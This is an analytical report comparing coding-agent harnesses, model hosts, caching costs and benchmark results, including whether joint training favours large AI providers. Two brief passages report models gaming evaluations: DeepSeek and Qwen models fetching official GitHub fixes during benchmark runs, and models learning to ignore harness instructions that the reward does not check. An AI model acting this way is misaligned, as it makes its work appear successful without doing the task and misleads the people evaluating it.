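Tool calls can also arrive in fragments that the agent's interface can't display, and the developer has to write code to shorten long conversations.

None of these features requires access to a closed model, so open projects can supply them. Mozilla.ai's own attempt is Otari, an open-source gateway that sits between the agent and the model. It accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats and can forward them to more than 40 providers. It adds search, isolated code execution, file uploads for local models and cost tracking that counts cached tokens. Someone still has to run the machines that search and execute code, and Mozilla.ai offers to do this as a hosted service. The developer's view that model quality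 is no longer part of the gap seems too strong, since open models still lag by several months on most tests. But the list of missing features is specific enough for any customer to check.

DeepSeek has addressed the conversion problem with deepseek-recipe, which converts between the common API formats and the model's token sequences using the same logic as the official API, Global Times reports. A host that adopts it doesn't have to write its own formatting and parsing code for DeepSeek's models, the kind of code that caused most of the trouble with Kimi on vLLM. But deepseek-recipe can't prevent a host from rounding the weights or shortening the context, and it doesn't provide search or file storage.

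DeepInfer itself may make other faults easier to find. Two of its features keep outputs identical from run to run, although Riley notes that they work only on Nvidia hardware. A host could use them to compare two versions of its set-up token by token, whereas Moonshot's test has to allow for random variation, which can hide a small fault.

### Faults in Anthropic's own service

Anthropic controls its model, its serving software and its API, yet it has had some of the same problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

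The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and some had many because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. On Amazon's cloud, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%, so even a closed model can differ between hosts.

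The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

The third bug came from an attempt to fix a precision fault. Anthropic's software calculated token probabilities in 16 bits, but on Google's chips the compiler (the program that prepares code for the chip) converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the choice. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. When it rewrote the code in August 2025 to fix the fault, it removed the workaround and exposed another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

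Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start a full investigation until late that month, partly because its tests hadn't detected the damage. Users could send examples of bad answers, but they couldn't inspect the servers. The engineer who got Kimi working on vLLM found the first fault by building the prompt separately and sending it straight to the engine, which nobody outside Anthropic and its cloud partners could have done with Claude.

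The next round of complaints, in spring 2026, had a different cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change to Claude Code | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers, but users found them less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting reasoning on every later turn |
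| Instruction to keep text short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The middle change was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session, but it kept deleting Claude's record of why it had made its earlier choices, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes used up customers' usage limits faster. These changes didn't affect the API, so customers could have avoided them by using Claude with a different harness, unless it was built on Anthropic's agent software kit.

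Outages are a separate risk. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes, and Opus 4.8 had problems for another 80 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records another rise in errors on 27 November. Both reports list only Anthropic's own products and API as affected, so customers with an account at one of the licensed clouds may have been able to switch. Kimi K3 customers have more hosts to switch to, provided they have checked that their agent works on them.

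## How agent harnesses work and how much they change results

The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 were all to the harness, not to Claude's weights. Researchers' estimates of how much switching harnesses changes the same model's results range from almost nothing to 48 percentage points.

### Fixing a bug, step by step

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that an online shop charges tax twice on discounted orders. The harness first assembles a preamble from a system prompt and tool definitions. The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as "run the tests before finishing". Each tool definition gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. For example, Codex's shell tool takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit.

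*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured preambles of 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, an open-source harness whose only tool is a shell.

The model responds with an action, in this case a request to search the code for the word "tax". The harness runs the search and adds the output, called an observation, to the conversation. Before running a command, the harness may ask the developer for permission or restrict the command to certain folders. Codex restricts its own shell tool this way, but Bolin notes that tools the user connects from other servers need their own safeguards.

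If the search finds 60 files, the model can read them all or have a sub-agent read them. A sub-agent is another model instance with its own conversation. Claude Code often uses Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, for this exploration, according to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026). The sub-agent returns a short report, so the main conversation doesn't fill up with the contents of 60 files.

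The model then edits the tax function and runs the tests. If a test fails, the error message becomes the next observation and the model tries again. Some harnesses leave all checking to the model, while others add their own checks. The harness that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built for *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* checks every step, looks for repeated actions and can return to any of the last ten saved states.

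When a long task reaches the model's context limit, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode compact the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version, while mini-SWE-agent stops. Liu and Han ran the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent on 45 hard tasks, and 11 attempts ended at the context limit, though the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too.

If the model never writes a final message, the loop stops when it reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens, whether or not the bug is fixed.

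### Keeping the start of the prompt unchanged

When a harness resends a conversation, prefix caching works only up to the first difference from the previous request. The server has to recompute everything after that point, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains.

The prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* show how much caching matters. New input costs $8 per million tokens, and cached input costs $0.20. Anthropic usually charges 25% more than the input price to store text in the cache for five minutes, which would be $10 per million tokens here. In a hypothetical 50-step task with a 20,000-token preamble, where each step adds 2,000 tokens, the harness sends 3.45 million tokens in total, of which only 118,000 are new.

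| Start of the prompt | Input cost of the session |
|---|---|
| Never changes | $1.85 |
| Changes once, at step 41 | $2.81 |
| Changes at every step | $34.50 |
| No caching at all | $27.60 |

A clock in the system prompt is enough to cause the third case, which costs more than having no cache because it adds the price of storing text that the harness never reuses. Caching matters more as tasks get longer. A 100-step session sends about 3.4 times as many tokens as a 50-step session, but only 1.8 times as many new tokens.

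Anthropic therefore puts the parts that change least at the start of Claude Code's prompt: the system prompt and tools, then the project's rules, session details and finally the conversation. If a file changes or the date becomes outdated, the harness adds a message and leaves the earlier text alone. It also keeps the same tools throughout. In Claude Code's planning mode, the model shouldn't edit files, but removing the editing tools would invalidate the cache, so the harness keeps them and adds an instruction not to use them.

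Compaction can also fail to use the cache. If the harness sends the summary request as a new conversation with a different system prompt, the customer pays full price for all the text being summarized, which is $0.80 for 100,000 tokens of Fable 5.2. Claude Code adds the summary request to the end of the existing conversation, so the same tokens cost $0.02.

Switching to a cheaper model mid-conversation can raise the bill, because the new model has to reread the conversation as uncached input. Cached tokens cost $0.20 per million on Claude Opus 5.5, so rereading the conversation is cheaper on another model only if its uncached input costs less than that.

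*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested caching in over 500 sessions of a web research agent. For comparison, some prompts began with a unique code so that the cache never matched. With the best caching method for each of four closed models, costs fell by 41% to 80% and the first token arrived 6% to 31% sooner. Caching the entire conversation was not always best, and with GPT-4o it delayed the first token by 8.8%.

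Open harnesses can copy all of these methods, since Anthropic has published them, but they also need a host whose cache works well. A mismatch between harness and host can be expensive. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts. They found that 82 tasks cost $205 with Claude Code and $52 with Terminus-2, a simpler open harness, and they warn that a low cache hit rate can inflate Claude Code's costs on OpenRouter.

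### Large differences in published scores

The largest estimates of harness effects come from existing leaderboards. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collected 64 pairs of scores from nine benchmarks, where each pair came from the same model taking the same test in two different harnesses. The median gap was 15.6 points. The largest was 48 points, for OpenAI's o4-mini on a small set of software bugs. The model solved 6% of them in a general-purpose harness and 54% in SWE-agent, a harness built for this kind of work.

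Most of Donahue's pairs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs models in several harnesses and records the cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL's data on 18 models to study score and cost together. In the strongest cases, a model reached the same accuracy in a specialised harness at about a hundredth of what it cost in HAL's general one. They estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of progress.

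They also asked whether models or harnesses explained more of the variation in scores. They converted each score *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which makes a gain from 94% to 95% count almost five times as much as a gain from 50% to 51%. A regression using only the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost explained roughly half the variation (adjusted R² = 0.519). Adding the identity of the harness improved the fit more than adding that of the model.

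The comparison probably favours harnesses because most specialised harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each one's effect to that benchmark, while it estimates a single average effect for each model across all benchmarks. Better models also tend to cost more, so the regression attributes some of their advantage to cost. Gundlach and colleagues stress that their results depend on using HAL's general harness as the baseline, and that the specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their tests.

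### Smaller differences in most controlled tests

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 terminal tasks, for 300 attempts in all.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
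| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

The pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points, and most of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The token counts differ by a factor of about 40, but Goose's figures look too low. With Qwen, Goose's 28,142 tokens per solved task and 48% pass rate come to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn over an average of 18 turns. That is less than mini-SWE-agent's preamble alone. A harness that resends its instructions and the conversation every turn can't use so few, so Goose probably leaves much of its input out of the total. Vats and Golev acknowledge that Goose reports tokens differently, though they consider the ratio robust. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK report tokens in the same way, and OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many per solved task.

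The harnesses also failed in different ways. By Vats and Golev's classification, Goose and OpenCode failed mostly by stopping without a solution. OpenHands-SDK rarely did this, but it submitted a wrong solution in 14 of its 100 attempts, so a developer using it would need to check its work more carefully.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger effects on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web browsing and reading files. It tested five closed models in three harnesses on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The first harness, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third writes a plan and then carries it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the second harness. This 28-point gap excludes attempts hit by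 a technical fault in Anthropic's service. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

However, ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The two planning harnesses shared the same tools, and in Starace's statistical model, Opus gains nearly the same amount over its ReAct score with either one. The tools may therefore explain much of the 28-point difference. GPT-5.5's score changed by only about 6 points on the same questions.

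Liu and Han's study, from October 2026, is the best-controlled coding study. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many runs unchanged. They also cut off the agents' web access, because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts in early runs.

No harness led consistently. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, most differences between harnesses were within 5 points. The harness's effect on cost depended on the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest, but GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode.

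The evidence suggests that Claude Code's design alone does not give Anthropic a large advantage in coding. On the 45 hard tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even removing the shell or the file-editing tools from Claude Code changed the earlier Opus 5's results by no more than one task in 45.

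Donahue had earlier found the opposite on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code and 42.2% in CORE-Agent, a harness built for that benchmark. The models and tasks are different, so both results may be right, but Donahue's is a poor guide to how much Claude Code improves results on ordinary bug fixes now.

### Why the estimates disagree

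The quality of the worse harness accounts for much of the disagreement. HAL's general harness makes a model take every action by writing Python code, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Liu and Han compared mature products that all let the model search, edit and test code. A harness can also score badly because it isn't properly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

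Benchmarks also differ in how much they depend on the harness. A coding agent can do most of its work with a shell, while a GAIA agent without a good way to search or open files may fail even if it reasons well. In Donahue's data, the median gap was 31 points on the small set of software bugs and 27 on GAIA, but only 8 on a set of web tasks where most harnesses had similar designs.

The way pairs were selected makes some of the published gaps larger. For pairs from SWE-bench's public repository, Donahue took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring system for each model. These gaps span the full range of submitted systems, which is wider than the difference a user would expect between two reasonable choices.

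Chance adds a little more variation. When Liu and Han reran the same set-up, about 6 of 45 tasks changed outcome. At that rate, two equally good harnesses would typically differ by about four points on a test of that size, and the highest and lowest scores among ten such harnesses would differ by about 12. So chance can explain many small differences, but not Donahue's median of 15.6 points.

Whether harnesses matter more than models also depends on which models a study includes. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with similar coding scores and three harnesses they had built to range from minimal to full. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Shi and colleagues ran eight models, from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 54 benchmarks. The range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. Both results are largely to be expected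 given the models chosen.

Cost varies more than accuracy in most of these studies, partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%, while an agent can keep rereading files until it reaches a limit. But tokens are an imperfect measure of cost because most of an agent's input comes from the cache, which providers price differently. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash's developer charged 28.7% of the normal input price for cached input, compared with 3.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

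### Why harness and model effects don't simply add

If a harness were worth a fixed number of points, testers could measure its effect once and adjust every model's score. The results from Zhang and colleagues show why that doesn't work. They gave three models 100 software bugs in each harness and averaged two runs:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
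| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |

If GLM-5.1 had gained the same 8.5 points as GPT-5.4 between the minimal harness and the full one, it would have scored 61.0%, but it scored 65.5%. Each model also comes first in one of the three harnesses. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in the ranking of pairs of models, out of nine possible. But three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts, so these results alone would be weak evidence.

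In a clearer case, Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger task set when running Qwen3.8-27B. The likely cause is that Qwen's responses sometimes exceeded the limit on output length. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. A model that writes shorter responses would not have this problem. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

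A harness with a shorter preamble can also use more tokens overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. The conversation grew with each step, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest preamble.

Starace found that the effect of the harness differed across the five models (*p* < 0.0001). Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their harness, but Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from planning on the harder questions. Haiku, the smallest of the three, answered only 22.6% of the easier questions correctly with the plan-then-execute harness. Harness developers therefore can't assume that a method that helps a large closed model will also help a small open-weight one.

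These mixed effects don't always change the ranking of models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of long AI research tasks, compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Claude Code, OpenCode and each developer's own harness. Each model's best score out of three attempts changed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and the models stayed in the same order. Kimi's average score was lowest in Claude Code, mostly because its results there were less consistent.

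### Disclosing or fixing the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that a comparison of models means little unless readers know which harness each model used. For a fair comparison, they say, testers should either run every model in the same harness or run at least two models in at least two harnesses and report how much the model and the harness each affect the results. They also propose publishing a "Harness Card" with every score that lists the tools, the limits on steps and time, how the harness shortens conversations, when it retries and how it checks results.

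Their broader claim, that the harness often matters more than the model, is harder to defend after Liu and Han's results. But the weaker finding that a harness can help one model and hurt another is enough to justify disclosure. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific tasks and also found that the better harness depended on the model, as well as on the field.

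Shi and colleagues tested closed and open-weight models on 82 difficult tasks, using partly different harnesses. The three American closed models ran in their developers' own harnesses and in Terminus-2, while the open-weight models ran in Claude Code and Terminus-2.

| Model | Claude Code or developer's own harness | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 20.7% | 15.9% |
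| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 13.4% | 11.0% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 4.9% | 3.7% |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 19.5 points in the first column and by 9.7 in the second. Each model attempted each task once. The open models' totals differed by only one or two tasks between harnesses, but GPT-5.5 solved seven more tasks in Codex than in Terminus-2. Terminus-2 lacks built-in tools for images and the web, which probably explains part of its deficit.

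Using one harness for every model doesn't settle which of these gaps is right. Terminus-2 gives all the models the same tools, but its results don't show what GPT-5.5 can do in the product that customers use. Gundlach and colleagues suggest choosing the test design to suit the question. Testers should run the harness people will use if they want to predict performance in normal use, or try several and take the best result if they want to find the most a model can do.

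Liu and Han suggest rerunning the same set-up in every comparison. With 45 tasks, even a real difference of 13 points is statistically significant only about half the time. In one run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over two runs, the difference fell to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

### How weak harnesses hide risk

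Safety testers usually want to know the most a model can do, since a malicious user needs only one set-up that works. A model's score in any one harness is therefore a lower limit on its ability, apart from lucky runs. If a developer required extra safeguards for models scoring above 70% on Starace's harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 would not have needed them based on its 56% in ReAct, but would have based on its 84% in another harness.

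The mistake is harder to correct with an open-weight model. A hosted provider that discovers new risks can restrict access to its model or add safeguards on its servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back, and anyone can run them in a harness that didn't exist when the tests took place.

Good testing takes time and money. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested, and less on the others. METR treats its results as lower limits on what the models can do. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the developers' own harnesses with METR's. For each model, every harness got the same token budget, 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR warns that Claude Code and Codex may need more tokens than its own harnesses, so even an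 equal budget could understate what a model can do.

Testers can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by running several good harnesses with generous budgets and investigating attempts that failed for technical reasons. They should then repeat the best set-up, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. Liu and Han's results suggest that trying another mature coding harness usually adds little. The risk is greatest when testers use a harness with missing tools or a faulty connection to the test, or move to a kind of task that has no good harnesses yet.

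## What providers gain by training a model with its own harness

A company that develops both a model and a harness can train the model inside the harness its customers will use. Outsiders can copy a harness, but they can't retrain GPT or Claude to suit their own harnesses, so open projects would struggle to match any large gains from this kind of training. So far, tests show small, inconsistent gains in accuracy, and possibly larger cost savings.

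### How joint training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks that have an automatic grader, such as hidden tests for a software bug. In each attempt, the model reads the harness's instructions, calls its tools and receives its error messages. The grader then gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model try the same task several times and compares the results. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, use a simple version:

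advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the group

If two of six attempts succeed, the average is 0.33, so each success gets an advantage of 0.67 and each failure gets −0.33. Training then makes the tokens from the successful attempts more likely and those from the failed ones less likely.

This calculation doesn't separate programming skill from skill with the harness. Suppose the two successful attempts found the faulty line and also wrote the edit in the exact format the harness accepts. The update makes both behaviors more likely, and over many tasks the model learns to program and to use this particular edit tool.

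If all six attempts succeed, or all six fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The developer therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and the failures users encounter are a good source of ideas. If users often see the agent break a file when it edits several places at once, the developer can build practice tasks around such edits or redesign the edit tool. The model needs new training to use a redesigned tool, and once better trained it may need fewer instructions from the harness, so the developer keeps revising both the model and the harness.

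### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

Gabriel Chua, a developer experience engineer at OpenAI, wrote that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Chua, the models learn tool use and compaction during this training, and OpenAI shapes the harness around how the model plans and recovers from failure.

OpenAI's Codex edits files with a tool called apply_patch, which takes a block of text with a plus sign before each added line and a minus sign before each removed one. OpenAI trained the model to excel at this format, and its *Codex Prompting Guide* strongly recommends that outside developers copy the tool exactly. The guide adds that other tools, such as semantic search, can work but need more tuning.

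Codex models seem to have become less dependent on their harness. For GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI (2025) told developers to cut the tools down to a terminal and apply_patch. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* recommended the model only for coding in Codex or similar environments. According to the newer guide, written for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model can also use separate file-reading tools reliably. Warp, which makes its own coding agent, also found the latest Codex models much more robust outside Codex. After Warp made targeted changes to its harness, the Codex models performed 3% to 5% better than the equivalent standard GPT models. Warp's test was internal, but it suggests that outsiders can share the benefits of OpenAI's joint training if they adapt their harness to the model.

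Anthropic has been less explicit about training its models with its own harness. Its *Define tools* describes a shell tool and a text editor with fixed formats that outside developers can use. An outsider's tutorial, mathspp's *Write a coding agent from first principles*, reports that Anthropic trained its models on these tools. The idea that Anthropic trains Claude inside Claude Code is mostly outsiders' inference.

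The most detailed evidence is in *Better Models*, a blog post about Pi, a third-party coding harness. Pi's edit tool accepts a list of edits, each with two fields, the old text and the new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes invented extra fields such as "requireUnique", so Pi rejected edits that were otherwise correct. Older Claude models did not do this. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed this way about 20% of the time.

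The blogger attributes the errors to newer models having been trained in Claude Code or something like it. Claude Code's edit tool has a simpler format, with one optional extra field, and Claude Code silently removes fields it doesn't recognise. A model trained there would still get its reward after adding a stray field, so training would do little to discourage the error. This explanation fits the evidence, but only Anthropic can check it. Anthropic's strict mode is a fairly easy fix. It eliminated the errors in the blogger's runs, apparently by preventing the model from producing fields that the tool doesn't list, but it limits how complex the tools can be.

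Both companies also revise their harnesses as models improve. In an interview with Willison, the Claude Code team said they no longer recommend putting examples in the system prompt for recent models such as Fable 5. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI's Codex team told LinearB the team is removing parts of the harness as the models take over more of the work. If this continues, the harness will give providers less of an advantage, and more of what they learn from building it will end up in the models' weights.

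### Experiments on small models

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's training, but they can train small open-weight models in known harnesses and test them in others. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on successful attempts by the much larger Qwen3-32B. When all the attempts came from one harness, the small model improved in that harness, but its score in another sometimes fell almost to zero. Mixing attempts from three harnesses largely prevented this.

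They also tested knowledge of the task separately from knowledge of the harness. In what they call harness rehearsal, the instructions spell out every operation, so the model only practises carrying them out through the harness. On a test of multi-step function calls, the model scored 8.5% after learning the tasks through other harnesses, 32.5% after rehearsing in the target harness, and 58.8% after both.

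Reinforcement learning was much safer than distillation: training in one harness did not substantially reduce scores in the others and sometimes raised them. This may be because the distillation trained the model on the whole transcript, including the harness's own messages, while reinforcement learning used only the tokens the model produced. So a provider can probably use reinforcement learning to train a model for its own harness without making it much worse in others. An open developer who distils transcripts from Claude Code alone has more reason to worry about lower scores in other harnesses.

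*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on attempts from four coding harnesses. The average solve rate in those harnesses rose by 0.48 or 0.77 percentage points, depending on how the reinforcement learning advantages were calculated. Neither version improved significantly in a harness the model had not seen. Solve rates in the best and worst of the four harnesses differed by 7.13 points. However, the model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in each harness, and most of the training reused a fixed set of old attempts. A leading laboratory that generates new attempts with a much stronger model could gain far more.

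Some developers avoid training for a single harness. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in one harness may rely on it to decide when to reflect or stop, and then plan badly in others. KAT-Coder is therefore trained in Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and other harnesses. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) argues against training in commercial harnesses, because they contain many instructions and the reward doesn't measure whether the model follows them. Codex's prompt, for example, tells the model to be concise, but hidden tests check only whether the code works, so the model can learn to ignore the instruction. MiMo is instead trained in many minimal harnesses with interchangeable parts.

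### Does joint training favour large providers?

Gundlach and colleagues expect harnesses to concentrate the AI industry, partly because of joint training. In their example, Anthropic could train Claude in Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to Claude's strengths, and an outsider would need to train a foundation model to do the same. Joint training might also make Claude work less well in other harnesses. They compare this to Apple's power to favour its own applications in the App Store. They admit their data can't show that Anthropic benefits from joint training, and point only to Claude models' exceptionally good results in Claude Code.

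If joint training gave a large advantage, a model should do clearly better in its developer's harness than in others. *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, includes two such comparisons on 89 terminal tasks. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) quotes two more from the benchmark's official leaderboard. *Aftermarket Harnesses* (2026), by the investor Tunguz, reports results from the security company Endor Labs for Cursor, a third-party coding product.

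| Tester | Model | Developer's harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | GPT-5.5 | 57.3% (Codex) | 76.4% (Terminus-2) |
| Vals AI | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 71.9% (Terminus-2) |
| Official leaderboard | GPT-5.5 | 83.1% (Codex) | 78.0% (Terminus-2) |
| Official leaderboard | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9% (Claude Code) | 66.1% (Terminus-2) |
| Endor Labs | GPT-5.5 | 61.5% (Codex) | 87.2% (Cursor) |
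| Endor Labs | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.2% (Claude Code) | 91.1% (Cursor) |

The developer's harness scores lower in four of the six comparisons, but the GPT-5.5 results are suspicious. The model's Codex score at Vals AI is 26 points lower than on the same benchmark's official leaderboard, probably because the settings differed. Vals AI's Codex runs averaged 3 minutes 22 seconds, less than half as long as its Terminus-2 runs, so Codex may have used less reasoning or stopped early. The leaderboard's two GPT-5.5 entries used the same high reasoning effort, and Codex led by 5.1 points. For the Claude models, Claude Code ranges from 2.8 points ahead to 3.9 points behind. Liu and Han's larger comparison also found no clear lead for Claude Code.

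None of these tests isolates the effect of joint training, because the harnesses also differ in quality. Cursor might have a better harness, which would hide whatever Anthropic gained from training its model in Claude Code. Isolating that gain would require comparing the same model before and after its training in Claude Code, and only Anthropic could run that test.

The advantage may be in cost more than in accuracy. In Vals AI's tests, Opus 4.8 solved two fewer tasks in Claude Code than in Terminus-2, but each task cost $0.97 instead of $2.41 and took 6 minutes instead of 15.5. Claude Code used only 29% fewer tokens, so most of the 60% saving probably came from better caching or from giving some of the work to a cheaper model. Developers of open harnesses can copy either method.

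Outsiders also may not have to pay for a foundation model, because a harness developer can start from existing open weights and continue training them in its own harness, as Le and colleagues did on a small scale. But controlling both the model and the harness doesn't make up for a weaker model. Vals AI lists Composer 2.5, which Cursor offers, at 58.4% in Cursor's command-line tool. Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a single large graphics card, got the same score in Terminus-2.

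### Open harnesses and Kimi Code

OpenCode, OpenHands and Goose are open-source harnesses that can run models from many developers, so a user can switch models and keep the same tool. These projects can't train GPT or Claude to suit their harnesses, but they can adapt their harnesses to the models. OpenAI makes this easier by publishing the Codex command-line program, which it says community feedback has helped shape. The newsletter writer rickhigh notes that DeepSeek and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, have also published their harnesses. Michael Bolin, who leads the open-source Codex project, told Turing Post that the model will "dominate the experience", but that the harness still has a lot of room for innovation.

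Moonshot has released both a model, Kimi K3, and a harness, Kimi Code. The Kimi K3 model card lists a score of 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Kimi Code, while Artificial Analysis measured 85.0% in its own harness, as Sukhareva points out. That difference is about three tasks in 89, and some of it may come from how the testers ran the benchmark. Vals AI measured 80.9% in Terminus-2, which Artificial Analysis used for Claude and may have used for Kimi. The two independent results therefore differ by 4.1 points, more than the 3.3 points between Moonshot's result and Artificial Analysis's.

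On other tests, K3 does about equally well in Kimi Code and in other companies' harnesses. On Moonshot's private coding benchmark, it scored 72.9% in Kimi Code and 73.7% in Claude Code. On DeepSWE, another coding test, it scored 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent. These figures barely support the model card's claim that K3 works best with Kimi Code. According to Le and colleagues, Moonshot varied the harness during K3's training, so it may not have wanted a close fit with Kimi Code. This makes sense for a company whose customers can run the weights anywhere.

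Other companies are also building harnesses for open-weight models. Backboard reports that its harness scored 85.4% officially on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 91% in an experimental run, which it presents as a sign of what open-weight models can achieve. It plans to release the code.

### Models that improve harnesses

Gundlach and colleagues give two more reasons to expect concentration. They think companies will use more and more computing power to improve harnesses, and good harnesses may help expensive models more than cheap ones. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on both.

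Evo-Bench tests how well one model can improve another model's harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash does the tasks, starting with a simple harness for running shell commands and submitting an answer. A second model, the evolver, studies DeepSeek-V4-Flash's failures on 160 practice tasks, rewrites the harness and tests the new version. It can repeat this up to 20 times in 48 hours. Evo-Bench then scores the final harness on 448 new tasks in web search, office work and general agent work. The original harness scored 29.7 on these new tasks.

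| Who improved the harness | Weights | Final score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 46.3 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 45.8 | 16.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 43.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 39.4 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 39.1 | 9.4 |
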